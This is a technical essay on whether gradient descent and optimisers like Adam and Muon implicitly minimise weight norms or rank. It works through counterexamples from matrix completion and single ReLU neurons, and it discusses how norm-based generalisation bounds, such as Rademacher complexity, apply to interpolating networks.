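The strongest result against an exact norm principle concerns the smallest possible nonlinear network, a single neuron σ(w·x). *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss* (Vardi and Shamir, 2020) studies this neuron trained by gradient flow from zero. If σ is strictly increasing, training that fits the data ends at the minimum-norm interpolant, as in a linear model. This is not true for a ReLU, which is flat for negative inputs.

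Their counterexample has three training examples, (3, −1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, γ, γ), with targets 16, 18 and 0. For every γ ≥ 0, the weights (5, −1, s) fit all three as long as s ≤ 0, and the smallest norm is at s = 0. The gradient initially moves the weights in the direction (120, 20, 0), so the second weight becomes positive. If γ > 0, this makes the neuron active on the third example, whose target is zero, and the flow lowers the third weight. Later the second weight falls towards −1 and the neuron becomes inactive on that example. That example then contributes no gradient, so the third weight stays below zero. It ends at about −0.04 for γ = 1, −0.11 for γ = 2 and −0.21 for γ = 5.

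Suppose that training always converged to the interpolant with the lowest value of some function R(w). The points (5, −1, 0) and (5, −1, −0.04) both fit the data for γ = 0 and for γ = 1, but training converges to the first in one case and the second in the other, so R must have the same value at both. Rotating the data rotates the training path, and rescaling the targets rescales it, so the same equality holds for many other pairs of points. Vardi and Shamir link these pairs and conclude that R is constant everywhere except possibly at zero. No function of the weights, norm or otherwise, can therefore exactly describe which interpolant gradient flow reaches for this neuron.

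Even for γ = 5, the final norm in the counterexample is less than 0.1% above the minimum. Vardi and Shamir also prove that if a single neuron trained from zero fits the data, its final norm is at most twice the minimum. This is because gradient flow never increases the distance to any interpolant. If w* is the interpolant with the smallest norm, training starts at distance ‖w*‖ from it and must end within that distance.

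Vardi and Shamir reach a similar negative conclusion for a network with one hidden ReLU neuron and a trained output weight. The only preference that a function of the weights can capture is for the two layers to have equal norms. This result depends on an assumption about where training ends for two particular data sets, which they support with simulations but do not prove.

The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes a proof that gradient flow takes two-layer ReLU networks to the minimum-norm interpolant in the special case where the training examples are mutually orthogonal and the starting weights meet certain conditions. For nonlinear networks with regression losses in general, it calls current understanding "very limited".

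### Is the account still implicit?

Poggio and Liao reply that their theory is consistent with the theorem, because weight decay is an explicit regulariser and the theorem concerns training without one. This is correct, but it gives up the original claim for networks trained with weight decay. If the loss penalises the norm, the control of complexity is no longer hidden, and the remaining question is how well gradient descent minimises the penalised loss. That question is worth answering because many practitioners use weight decay and normalisation. But the puzzle was that networks generalise without such a penalty, and weight decay barely changed the test accuracy of the small Inception network that Zhang and colleagues trained.

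The effect of small starting weights is the implicit part of the account. Vardi and Shamir's neuron starts at exactly zero, the most favourable case, and still does not reach the minimum norm, so small starting weights cannot guarantee exact minimisation. Poggio and Liao claim only a bias towards small norms that is useful for classification. The counterexample does not refute that claim, because its targets are not class labels and its final norm is very close to the minimum.

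An approximate bias towards small norms might also be enough for the wider argument, because if a bound on test error is proportional to the norm, doubling the norm only doubles the bound. But the factor of two holds for a single neuron, and Xu and colleagues give no comparable guarantee for deep networks. They report that without weight decay, gradient descent sometimes fitted the data with a large ρ. These runs differed from those that reached a small ρ in the scale of the initial weights, which the experimenters had chosen.

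## Rank instead of norm: the matrix completion counterexample

The norm of Vardi and Shamir's neuron exceeded the minimum by less than 0.1%. In matrix completion, the task of predicting the missing entries of a matrix from the observed ones, gradient flow can exceed the minimum norm by an arbitrarily large amount. The evidence comes mainly from linear networks, and it led several researchers to propose that training minimises rank instead of norm. Poggio's group at first conjectured that rank played no part in generalisation, but later found a low-rank bias in networks trained with weight decay.

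The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches space along perpendicular directions. Its rank is the number of nonzero singular values, and its nuclear norm is their sum.

### The nuclear-norm conjecture

Suppose W is a table of film ratings with most entries missing. We can factor it as W = W₂W₁ and run gradient descent on the two factors until their product matches the observed entries. This is a two-layer linear network, which Soudry and colleagues call "perhaps the simplest deep model one can study in full". The observed entries are the training set and the missing ones are the test set. If the factors' inner dimension is large enough, their product can be any matrix, so fitting the observed entries does not constrain the others.

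Even so, Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) found in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* that gradient descent from small weights recovers low-rank matrices well. They conjectured that, in the limit of infinitely small steps and initial weights, it converges to the fit with the smallest nuclear norm. The nuclear norm of W is the minimum of ½(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²) over all pairs of factors with product W, so the conjecture is premise 3 for this network under the square loss.

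They proved it for symmetric matrices when the training data are weighted sums of entries and the matrices of those weights commute (multiplying them in any order gives the same result). For example, suppose we know only that a 2×2 matrix W satisfies 2W₁₁ + W₂₂ = 2, and training starts from 10⁻⁶ times the identity. Gradient flow multiplies W₁₁ by e^(4s) and W₂₂ by e^(2s), where s grows until the equation holds. By then W₁₁ has grown about a millionfold, to nearly 1, but W₂₂ only about a thousandfold, to 0.001. This is close to the solution with the least nuclear norm, which has W₁₁ = 1 and W₂₂ = 0. The argument fails when the weight matrices do not commute, which is the case for most sets of individual matrix entries.

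For those cases Gunasekar and colleagues relied on experiments. They ran a grid of up to 150,000 completion problems with 3×3 matrices, and from small starts the nuclear norm was almost always close to the minimum. They also used MovieLens, a set of about 100,000 film ratings:

| Solution | Nuclear norm | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Least nuclear norm | 8,391 | 0.288 |
| Gradient descent on the factors | 8,876 | 0.263 |
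| Gradient descent directly on W | 20,912 | 1.000 |

Descent on the factors clearly favours a low nuclear norm, but it stopped at a norm 6% above the minimum, and its solution predicted better than the minimum-norm solution. Gunasekar and colleagues saw similar gaps in other experiments and said they might be due to numerical error or might mean that the conjecture needed weakening.

### The effect of depth

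When many entries are observed, the matrix with the lowest nuclear norm is also the true low-rank matrix, so experiments cannot distinguish a preference for low norm from one for low rank. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Hu and colleagues, 2019) therefore tested 100×100 matrices of rank 5 and 10 with fewer observed entries. Gradient descent found solutions with a higher nuclear norm than the minimum-norm solution but a lower effective rank, a continuous version of rank that is 2 for two equal singular values and close to 1 if one dominates. Writing the matrix as a product of three factors instead of two lowered the effective rank further and improved predictions.

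They traced this to how fast singular values grow. With N factors, a singular value σ grows at a rate proportional to σ^(2−2/N) times how strongly the loss pulls on it. If one singular value is 100 times another and the pull on both is equal, the two grow equally fast with one factor, but the larger grows 100 times as fast with two factors and 464 times as fast with three.

Depth does not always produce the lowest rank, however. Suppose we observe only the diagonal of a 3×3 matrix W, with entries 1, 1 and 0, and start every factor at the same small multiple of the identity. Gradient flow never creates off-diagonal entries, so it ends at the diagonal matrix, which has rank 2. Setting W₁₂ and W₂₁ to 1 would fit the observed entries equally well and leave the nuclear norm unchanged, but lower the rank to 1. With three factors, it would also lower the smallest possible sum of squared weights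 from 6 to about 4.8. Training here minimises neither the rank nor the norm of the weights. Arora and colleagues used an example of this kind to rule out the norms that deep factorisations would most naturally minimise, and suspected that no single norm could describe the bias.

### A 2×2 matrix whose norm diverges

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, proved a stronger result with a very small problem. The observed entries are W₁₂ = 1, W₂₁ = 1 and W₂₂ = 0, and W₁₁ is free. The determinant of W is

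det W = W₁₁W₂₂ − W₁₂W₂₁,

so every exact fit has determinant −1, whatever the value of W₁₁.

Suppose that the product of the factors starts with a positive determinant. With two or more factors, the growth law slows a singular value down as it approaches zero, so it never gets there in finite time. The absolute value of the determinant is the product of the singular values, so the determinant cannot reach zero either, and it stays positive. Training can therefore never reach an exact fit. It can only approach one, and throughout training

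W₁₁W₂₂ > W₁₂W₂₁.

As the fit improves, the right-hand side tends to 1 and W₂₂ tends to 0, so W₁₁ must grow without limit. If the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, |W₁₁| is at least 68 when the loss is 10⁻⁴ and at least 705 when it is 10⁻⁶. Every norm of W therefore goes to infinity. Meanwhile, W gets closer to rank 1. For example, the matrix with W₁₁ = 100, W₂₂ = 0.01 and ones elsewhere has rank 1.

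The fit with the smallest nuclear norm has W₁₁ = 0. Both of its singular values are 1, which gives it the highest effective rank of all the fits. Gradient descent on the entries of W, starting from zero, would find this fit because the loss does not depend on W₁₁, so the divergence comes from training the factors.

The theorem assumes gradient flow and layers that start balanced, with W_{l+1}ᵀW_{l+1} = W_lW_lᵀ for neighbouring layers. Small random weights satisfy this approximately. The theorem also requires the determinant to be positive at the start, which is true for half of all starts under common random initialisations. Razin and Cohen's proof that the loss converges to zero covers only the case of two factors whose product starts as a small multiple of the identity. In their experiments with ordinary gradient descent, the free entry also grew as the loss fell. The effect was stronger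 with smaller steps, smaller starting weights and, especially, three or more factors, but the runs eventually deviated from the predicted curve.

The example does not require the observed value to be exactly zero. If W₂₂ is observed as 0.01 and the determinant starts positive, any fit that training reaches has W₁₁ ≥ 100 and a nuclear norm of at least 100. The minimum nuclear norm among all fits is 2, at W₁₁ = 0.01.

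### Greedy low-rank learning

Because W diverges, Razin and Cohen's example does not formally refute the 2017 conjecture, which assumes that training converges. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) gives a counterexample that does refute it. In one instance, training reaches a fit with a nuclear norm of 20,002, although another fit has a nuclear norm of 400.

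They found it by working out what gradient flow does from an extremely small initialisation. Near zero, the flow amplifies the direction in which the loss falls fastest far more than any other, so W is at first almost rank 1. Training then improves this rank-1 matrix until it reaches a stationary point. If another direction would still lower the loss, that direction grows next and the rank rises to 2. This repeats until W fits the data. For example, suppose every entry of a symmetric matrix with eigenvalues 2 and 1 is observed, and training starts from 10⁻⁶ times the identity. The eigenvalue 2 then appears in W at a time of about 3.5, and the eigenvalue 1 at about 6.9.

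Li and colleagues call this procedure greedy low-rank learning. It is a heuristic for finding low-rank fits and does not guarantee the lowest rank. Their equivalence result for two factors requires, among other things, that a single direction reduces the loss fastest, which is not true in the diagonal example above. For deeper factorisations, they prove the equivalence only for early training, but they show that depth makes the low-rank bias appear at larger, more practical starting weights.

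### How far the counterexample reaches

Under the square loss, the theorem also counts against the MIT argument, even though the theorem concerns the norm of the product matrix W and the MIT argument concerns the weights of the layers. The Frobenius norm of W is at most ρ, the product of the layers' Frobenius norms, so ρ goes to infinity when the norm of W does.

A better reply is that the MIT argument is about classification. If all three observed entries are +1 or −1, like class labels, the rank-1 completion also has the least nuclear norm, so the conflict disappears. For exponential-type losses, the claim also concerns only the direction of the weights. Soudry and colleagues describe a follow-up in which Gunasekar's group found that, under extra assumptions about convergence, descent on the factors with an exponential loss leads to the maximum margin for a fixed nuclear norm. The counterexample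 therefore does not contradict the margin theorems for exponential-type losses.

Poggio and Liao's reply to Vardi and Shamir was that Poggio and Liao's theory includes weight decay. That reply only partly works here. Weight decay would keep W₁₁ finite, since the penalty grows with the weights. But it shrinks singular values without ever making them zero, so gradient flow from a balanced start with a positive determinant would keep the determinant positive and still could not reach the minimum-norm fit, whose determinant is −1.

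The evidence is much weaker for nonlinear networks than for linear ones. Razin and Cohen replaced matrices with tensors, which are arrays with three or more indices. A factorised tensor corresponds to a network whose units multiply their inputs together. In experiments on arrays such as 8×8×8, gradient descent from small weights found solutions of low tensor rank, and this tendency was stronger when the starting weights were smaller. They believe that norms cannot explain implicit bias in matrix factorisation, "let alone in deep learning altogether", and hypothesise that some notion of rank may be the key to generalisation. But they did not test ReLU networks, and it is not obvious how to define the rank of the function such a network computes.

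### Low rank from mini-batches and weight decay

Two interpolants with the same ρ have the same margin on every training example, even if the ranks of their weight matrices differ. In January 2021 Poggio and Liao wrote that it was unclear whether rank mattered to their analysis of generalisation, and conjectured that it did not.

The group returned to the subject a year later. Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, whose authors include Poggio, studied the rank of each layer's weight matrix, not of the whole function. In a fully connected layer, the gradient from one training example is a column vector times a row vector and so has rank at most 1. The gradient from a batch of B examples has rank at most B. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, each step also multiplies the existing weights by 1 − 2ηλ. After n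 steps, the layer is therefore

(1 − 2ηλ)ⁿ × (the weights n steps ago) + (a matrix of rank at most nB).

The first term fades exponentially. If the norm of the layer settles down, then late in training the normalised weight matrix lies within a distance ε of some matrix of rank at most

B ln(2/ε) / (2ηλ).

For convolutional layers, the formula has an extra factor, the number of patches the filter is applied to. It predicts lower rank for smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay, and gives no bound without weight decay.

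The bound's numerical value is usually too large to be useful. Galanti and colleagues chose B = 6, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.008 to show that the bound can fall below the width of a network with 10,000 units per layer. These settings give about 7,100 for ε = 0.3. With more ordinary settings, such as B = 128, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the bound is in the millions even for a fully connected layer.

The predicted trends held in experiments on several architectures, including ResNet-18, a convolutional network with skip connections. Galanti and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 and counted the singular values larger than a thousandth of the largest one. This count fell with smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay. Without weight decay, the batch size made almost no difference.

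### Rank and test error

The evidence that low rank improves predictions is weak. When Galanti and colleagues reduced the batch size and kept the other settings fixed, rank fell and test accuracy rose, though all the networks fitted the training data perfectly. But smaller batches also add noise to the gradient and mean more steps per epoch, so weight decay acts more often. We therefore cannot tell from this comparison whether accuracy rose because of the lower rank, these other changes, or a change in norm. They describe the effect on generalisation as "marginal" and say that low rank is probably not necessary for generalisation. Their bound does not use the labels, so it applies equally to a network that memorises random ones.

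Chen, Yi and Yang (2024), in *Towards Better Generalization*, make a stronger claim for two-layer ReLU networks trained with the square loss. Suppose training reaches a point where the gradient, including weight decay, is zero for every possible batch. Swapping one example in a batch for another then leaves the gradient at zero, so every example must contribute the same rank-1 matrix to it. Weight decay must balance that contribution, so the first layer's weight matrix also has rank 1. If the batch gradients are only small, the matrix is close to rank 1, with an error that grows with the batch size and shrinks with stronger decay.

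On 9,000 MNIST digits, Chen and colleagues found that raising the weight decay on the first layer from 10⁻⁵ to 1 lowered the layer's stable rank (the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared largest singular value) from 600 to about 1. They report the best "generalization error" at the strongest decay, but by this they mean the gap between test and training error. On a second data set, of Californian house prices, stronger decay also raised the training error, so a smaller gap there need not mean better predictions. A rank-1 first layer is a severe restriction, because every hidden unit responds to the same weighted sum of the pixels. Chen and colleagues also derive a tighter bound on the gap for low-rank networks, a type of result discussed in "From small norm to small test error: what the bounds show".

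### When low norm implies low rank

Rank and norm can both correctly describe the same network. Galanti and colleagues cite a result by Ji and Telgarsky that every layer approaches rank 1 in deep linear networks trained with exponential-type losses on separable data. Those networks also reach the maximum margin, so the norm description is correct too.

Zangrando and colleagues connect neural collapse to low rank in nonlinear networks trained with weight decay. When training stops at a stationary point of the penalised loss, each weight matrix is proportional to the gradient of the unpenalised loss. If neural collapse is complete in an earlier layer, so that each class has a single set of features, a data set with ten classes gives a gradient of rank at most ten, however many images it contains. If the collapse is only approximate, the weight matrix's distance from rank ten is at most a constant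 times the remaining variation within classes, divided by the decay strength λ. Unlike the bound of Galanti and colleagues, this bound does not depend on batch size. In four-layer networks trained on ten artificial clusters, the weight matrices came closer to rank ten as the clusters became tighter and the decay stronger. Since collapse also minimises the weight norm under certain constraints, low rank can be a consequence of low norm.

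In linear networks, whether minimising the weight norm conflicts with minimising rank can depend on depth. The smallest sum of squared weights an L-layer network needs to represent a matrix is L times the sum of σ^(2/L) over the matrix's singular values σ. As L grows, each non-zero term approaches 1, so the sum approaches the rank. In the 2×2 example with W₂₂ = 0.01, the completion with the least nuclear norm has a smaller weight norm than the rank-1 completion for up to 13 layers and a larger one from 14 layers on. If W₂₂ is exactly 0, adding layers does not remove the conflict. Every exact fit then has rank 2 and singular values whose product is 1, so the weight norm is smallest at W₁₁ = 0 for any number of layers.

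## Other optimisers and single-pass training: which norm, if any

The results so far concern gradient descent, but developers train most large language models with other optimisers, such as Adam and Muon. These also tend towards particular solutions, though often not the ones with the smallest Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). With a constant learning rate, Adam need not minimise any fixed norm. Language models also raise a problem for the norm argument, because they usually train on each text about once and do not fit their training data exactly.

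### Steepest descent

Which step of a given length lowers the loss fastest depends on how one measures length. For a norm ‖·‖, steepest descent takes the step v that minimises

∇L·v + ½‖v‖².

The Euclidean norm gives v = −∇L, which is gradient descent. Measuring a step by the largest change to any single weight (the maximum-coordinate norm) gives sign descent, in which every weight moves by the same amount and the sign of its gradient determines the direction. Measuring a step by the sum of the absolute changes gives coordinate descent, in which only the weight with the largest gradient moves.

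The MIT argument is specific to the Euclidean case. Poggio and colleagues state this restriction for their comparison with constrained descent, and *Theory III* notes that ρ and V_k depend on the norm used for normalisation.

Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) proved in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* that, for linear models trained on separable data with the exponential loss, steepest descent in any norm converges to the maximum margin relative to that norm. This holds for any starting point and any sufficiently small step size.

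A continuous-time version of the proof is short. Let γ be the largest margin that weights of norm 1 can achieve. If the weights move at unit speed, their norm grows by at most t in time t. Moving in the maximum-margin direction would lower the loss L at a relative rate of at least γ, and steepest descent is at least as fast, so ln(1/L) grows by at least γt. No single example's loss exceeds the total, so the smallest unnormalised margin is at least ln(1/L). The ratio of this margin to the norm is therefore at least γ in the limit, and since it cannot exceed γ by definition, it tends to γ.

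No such result holds for the square loss. Gunasekar and colleagues fitted two training examples by steepest descent in a norm between the Euclidean norm and the sum of absolute values. The solution it reached depended on the step size, and even with infinitely small steps it was not the interpolant with the smallest norm.

### One training point, three answers

Suppose a linear model has a single training point, (2, 1), with label +1, and its weights start at zero. The gradient always points along −(2, 1). Gradient descent therefore moves the weights along (2, 1), sign descent along (1, 1) and coordinate descent along (1, 0). Scaled to margin 1, the solutions are:

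| Method | Weights | Euclidean norm | Largest weight | Sum of weights | Output at (−1, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0.4, 0.2) | **0.447** | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Sign descent | (0.333, 0.333) | 0.471 | **0.333** | 0.667 | +0.167 |
| Coordinate descent | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.5** | −0.5 |

Each method minimises its own norm, shown in bold. All three fit the training point, but sign descent assigns the new point (−1, 1.5) to the opposite class from the other two. The training data give no reason to prefer either answer. Premise 4, that a smaller norm means a lower test error, therefore must specify which norm, and the right one may depend on the task.

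### Deep networks

*Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2024) extends Lyu and Li's theorem to steepest descent in any norm. The condition on the loss is the same, but the smoothed margin and the KKT conditions are defined using the optimiser's norm. Unlike the results for gradient flow, the theorem does not show that the direction of the weights converges.

Tsilivis and colleagues also tested whether these margins explain test accuracy. They labelled random inputs with a small network that had few nonzero weights, and trained wider networks on the results. Coordinate descent suits this task because it favours sparse weights, and more of its runs generalised well. But the runs with the best test accuracy were not consistently those with the largest margins. In another test, they trained with gradient descent until every training example was correct and then switched to coordinate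 descent. This improved test accuracy only slightly, far less than using coordinate descent throughout. They conclude that the early phase of training is important for generalisation. The margin theorems do not cover that phase, which counts against them as the main explanation.

### Adam

Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient, m, and squared gradient, v. It changes the weight by −η m/(√v + ε), where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant, 10⁻⁸ by default in PyTorch. When the gradient changes slowly, m is close to the gradient and √v is close to its absolute value, so m/√v is close to +1 or −1 and Adam behaves like sign descent.

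If training continues long enough, the gradients become much smaller than ε and Adam turns into a form of gradient descent. In early theorems, its bias was therefore Euclidean. Tsilivis and colleagues found that this bias is unlikely to matter in practice. When trained on two MNIST digits, Adam with the default ε first increased the maximum-coordinate margin and favoured the Euclidean margin only after the loss fell below about 10⁻⁷, long after accuracy had stopped changing. Most of the recent theory sets ε to zero.

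With that simplification, Gronich and Vardi (2026) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* that Adam's limit is a KKT point for the maximum-coordinate norm. They assume full-batch training in continuous time, a differentiable activation such as the squared ReLU, and weights that converge to a direction with a positive margin. The learning rate must also decay faster than t^(1/L − 1) for a network with L layers. In tests on 2,048 MNIST digits, each optimiser achieved the largest margin in its own norm. This also held for ordinary ReLU networks, which the theorem does not cover.

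The condition on the learning rate turned out to be essential. In November 2026 Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, analysed learning rates proportional to t^α, where α = 0 means a constant rate:

| Schedule | For three layers | What Adam's limit satisfies |
|---|---|---|
| α < 1/L − 1 | α < −0.67 | KKT conditions for the maximum-coordinate norm, in smooth networks |
| 1/L − 1 ≤ α ≤ 1/L − ½ | −0.67 ≤ α ≤ −0.17 | The same, if the gradient's direction converges and has no zero entries |
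| α > 1/L − ½ | α > −0.17 | KKT conditions for a weighted Euclidean norm that depends on the run |

The last row includes a constant learning rate for any network with more than two layers. The reason is v, Adam's running average of past squared gradients. In this regime the loss shrinks exponentially, at a rate set by how quickly v discounts old gradients. With PyTorch's default setting for v, the loss would fall tenfold about every 4,600 steps. The squared gradients shrink just fast enough that recent ones never displace the early ones in v, so the early gradients permanently determine the relative size of v for each weight. From then on, Adam acts like gradient descent with momentum and a different fixed learning rate for each weight. In 2018, Gunasekar and colleagues found a similar effect for the older optimiser AdaGrad, whose accumulated squared gradients stay bounded, so the starting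 point and step size continue to affect the solution.

Gronich and Vardi prove that in this regime no non-constant convex function of the weights, including any squared norm, can describe Adam's implicit bias on deep linear networks. For networks one unit wide, the result holds without assuming convexity. Their proof uses two-point data sets on which changing only the starting weights can move the final direction continuously. The result resembles Vardi and Shamir's for the square loss, but it applies to the exponential loss, for which a fixed norm does describe gradient descent's implicit bias.

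The pattern also held for three-layer ReLU networks trained on 1,024 MNIST digits. The fastest-decaying learning-rate schedule reached the largest maximum-coordinate margin, while under constant or nearly constant rates this margin was small and decreasing. The ordering was the same with the default ε and ordinary starting weights. Under a constant rate, Adam approaches a KKT point of *some* margin problem, but one can identify the norm only after observing the run. Saying that the run found a small-norm solution therefore does little to explain why that solution generalises.

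### Muon

Jordan and colleagues introduced Muon in 2024. In its ideal form, it averages each layer's gradient matrix over recent steps, then sets all the nonzero singular values of the result to 1. This is steepest descent in the spectral norm, which is a matrix's largest singular value. The first 2026 paper by Gronich and Vardi proves, under much the same assumptions as for Adam, that Muon's limit is a KKT point for minimising the largest spectral norm of any layer.

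This operation, called orthogonalisation, takes a lot of computation to do exactly for large matrices. The usual implementation divides the gradient by its Frobenius norm plus a constant ε = 10⁻⁷, then applies a polynomial five times to push the singular values towards 1. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, show that this implementation changes the limit of training. When the gradient is much smaller than ε, the operation just multiplies the gradient by a constant, so Muon becomes gradient descent. On separable data, a linear model trained this way converges to the *Frobenius* maximum margin.

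Their example is a matrix version of the one above, with the single training input diag(2, 1). The Frobenius solution is diag(0.4, 0.2) and the spectral one is diag(0.333, 0.333). If ε is zero, five steps of the standard polynomial lead to neither solution, and the first diagonal entry ends up between 0.56 and 0.75 times the second.

Practical runs probably do not reach the Frobenius limit. The polynomial's slope at zero is 3.4445, so five applications multiply very small singular values by about 485. Muon therefore starts to behave like gradient descent only when the gradient's norm is well below 10⁻⁹. For the logistic loss and inputs of norm 1, the theorem also requires a learning rate below about 10⁻⁹. Wu and colleagues did see the Frobenius limit in experiments with the exponential loss and a learning rate of 0.05, but in the settings they report, ε was far larger than the default.

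### Weight decay as a constraint

The margin theorems require the network to fit every training example. A separate group of results does not, but they require weight decay. AdamW is a version of Adam that shrinks every weight by a factor 1 − ηλ at each step, separately from the gradient. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, prove that if full-batch AdamW converges, its limit is a KKT point of

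minimise L(w) subject to |w_j| ≤ 1/λ for every weight j.

The two parts of an update cancel at the bound. Sign descent moves a weight by η, and decay moves it back by ηλ|w|, which equals η when |w| = 1/λ. In the example with the training point (2, 1), the exponential loss within these bounds is smallest at (1/λ, 1/λ), so the weights point along (1, 1), as they do under sign descent. Xie and Li's theorem requires a differentiable loss, a non-increasing learning rate whose sum diverges, and an average v that discounts old values no faster than m does.

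Chen, Li and Liu (2025), in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, prove the counterpart for Muon with exact orthogonalisation. Here the constraint is that each weight matrix has spectral norm at most 1/λ. Their result also covers gradients from random batches if the loss is smooth, the noise has bounded variance and the learning rate decays suitably. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) describes an equivalent result by Sfyraki and Wang, who identify weight-decayed Muon as a stochastic version of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a classical method for minimising a function within a bounded set.

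These constraints can be very loose. With λ = 0.1, a common setting, AdamW's bound allows every weight to reach 10. If the sign of a weight's gradient were random at each step, the weight's typical size would settle near √(η/2λ), which is about 0.04 for a learning rate η of 0.0003. In noisy training, the learning rate and decay together may therefore determine the size of the weights and keep them far below the bound. Because λ is set explicitly, only the choice of norm is implicit.

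Muon's geometry does not seem to keep the spectral norm small by itself. Lion, Hübler and colleagues (2026) report in *Muown* that the spectral norms of weight matrices drift upwards when language models are trained with Muon without weight decay. They attribute the drift mainly to growth in the magnitude of the matrices' rows.

### Training on each text once

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The same context can have several continuations, so no model can predict every token with certainty. If the weights kept growing and made the model ever more confident, its cross-entropy loss would eventually increase on the continuations it got wrong. So the argument that the weights grow without limit while their direction maximises a margin does not apply.

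The original puzzle also largely disappears in single-pass training. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports training models with a billion weights on 96 billion tokens for a single pass. If every token counts as an example, there are 96 examples per weight, so the model is not overparameterised in the sense used here. Each batch is also new to the model, so the loss on it before the update measures performance on new data. There is therefore little generalisation gap to explain, although one can still ask why the model predicts new text as well as it does.

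In those single-pass runs, weight decay brought no benefit, and models without it converged faster. Other experiments give a more mixed picture:

- *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that values below 0.1 had little effect on the loss after pretraining. Values between 0.1 and 3 helped in some settings and hurt in others. With 20 training tokens per weight, the best value was above 0.1, and it was lower for models trained on more tokens.
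- *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that a weight decay of 0.5 usually beat 0.1, except in the longest runs, on 16.8 billion tokens.
- *AlphaDecay* (2025) reports that weight decay substantially improved predictions on held-out text at every model size tested. Its coefficients were at most 10⁻⁵, which would have almost no effect in AdamW, so it may have applied the penalty differently.

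These gains do not show that small norms improve generalisation. When training and validation loss are nearly the same, a lower validation loss mostly means the model has learned more from the same number of tokens. Weight decay could cause this by changing the optimisation, for example because smaller weights can change direction faster. The finding that strong decay helps short runs more than long ones fits this explanation but does not prove it.

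The norm account becomes more relevant when developers repeat data, which they may have to do as high-quality text runs short. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) trained ordinary next-token language models for many passes over the same data. Results improved steadily as weight decay rose from 0.1 to 0.5, as one would expect if limiting the size of the weights reduces overfitting. But at the usual value of 0.1, validation loss still rose. So in the language-model setting closest to the original puzzle, the optimiser's own bias did not prevent overfitting, even with some explicit weight decay.

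## From small norm to small test error: what the bounds show

Premise 4, that a smaller norm means a lower test error, needs a theorem connecting the size of the weights to performance on new data. The bound that Poggio's group uses is proportional to the product norm ρ. For the networks in the group's 2023 experiments, it is about 39, but no error rate can exceed 1. Bounds for convolutional networks are much smaller, but they still do not show which of two networks predicts better. On some problems, training also finds a good classifier that no bound of the usual kind can show to be good.

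### Rademacher complexity

Suppose we replace the labels of N training examples with random signs σₙ, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The Rademacher complexity of a class of functions measures how well the class can match such signs:

R = E [ max_f (1/N) Σₙ σₙ f(xₙ) ],

where E is the average over all draws of the signs, and the maximum is over the functions in the class. A class with a single function has complexity zero, because its outputs agree with random signs as often as they disagree. A class that can produce every pattern of +1s and −1s has a complexity of at least 1.

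For example, take the linear functions w·x with ‖w‖ ≤ 1 and two training examples. The best w points along σ₁x₁ + σ₂x₂, so the maximum is half the length of that vector. If the examples are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the length is always √2 and R is 0.71. If both examples are (1, 0), the length is 2 when the signs agree and 0 when they differ, because no function can give one input two different labels, so R is only 0.5. For N perpendicular examples of length 1, R is 1/√N. Raising the cap on ‖w‖ from 1 to M multiplies R by M, and R does not depend on the number of weights.

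For deep networks, the proof removes one layer at a time, which researchers call peeling. Each layer multiplies the complexity by its norm, and removing the ReLU costs another factor of up to 2. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro's 2015 bound therefore contained the factor 2^L for L layers. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, peeled the layers inside an exponential and took the logarithm at the end, which turns 2^L into L ln 2. After some tuning, only the square root of this remains. For inputs of length at most 1 and layers of Frobenius norm at most 1, they obtain

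R ≤ (√(2 ln 2 · L) + 1)/√N.

With six layers, the factor for depth is 3.9 instead of 64.

### The bound for an interpolant

Xu and colleagues use the ramp loss to turn this into a bound on test error. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer, falls linearly to 0 as y f(x) rises from 0 to 1, and stays at 0 beyond that. It is never smaller than the classification error, so a bound on its expected value also bounds the test error. An interpolant that fits labels of +1 and −1 exactly has zero ramp loss on the training set.

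A standard theorem covers every function in a class that one fixes before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected ramp loss of each function is at most its training average plus 2R + 3√(ln(2/δ)/2N). However, one learns ρ only after training. Xu and colleagues therefore apply the theorem to every range of ρ between consecutive whole numbers, and give each range a share of the failure probability δ. By homogeneity, networks with product norm up to ρ have ρ times the complexity of unit-norm networks. Rounding ρ up to the next whole number adds at most 1, so

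test error ≤ 2(ρ + 1)·R + 3√(ln(2(ρ + 1)²/δ)/2N),

where R is now the complexity of unit-norm networks. The labels affect this bound only through ρ, so it is higher for random labels if they need larger weights.

Xu and colleagues' networks had six layers, 10,000 training pictures and ρ of about 500. The first term is then

2 × 501 × 3.88/100 ≈ 39.

The second term is only about 0.09 for δ = 5%. With the same ρ, it would take about 15 million examples to bring the first term down to 1, and more to make the bound informative. This calculation treats the network as dense, with every unit connected to every unit in the layer below, although four of its six layers are convolutional. It also understates the bound for a dense network, because ρ = 500 counts each filter once, while the dense theorem uses the norm of the full matrix, in which the filter appears many times.

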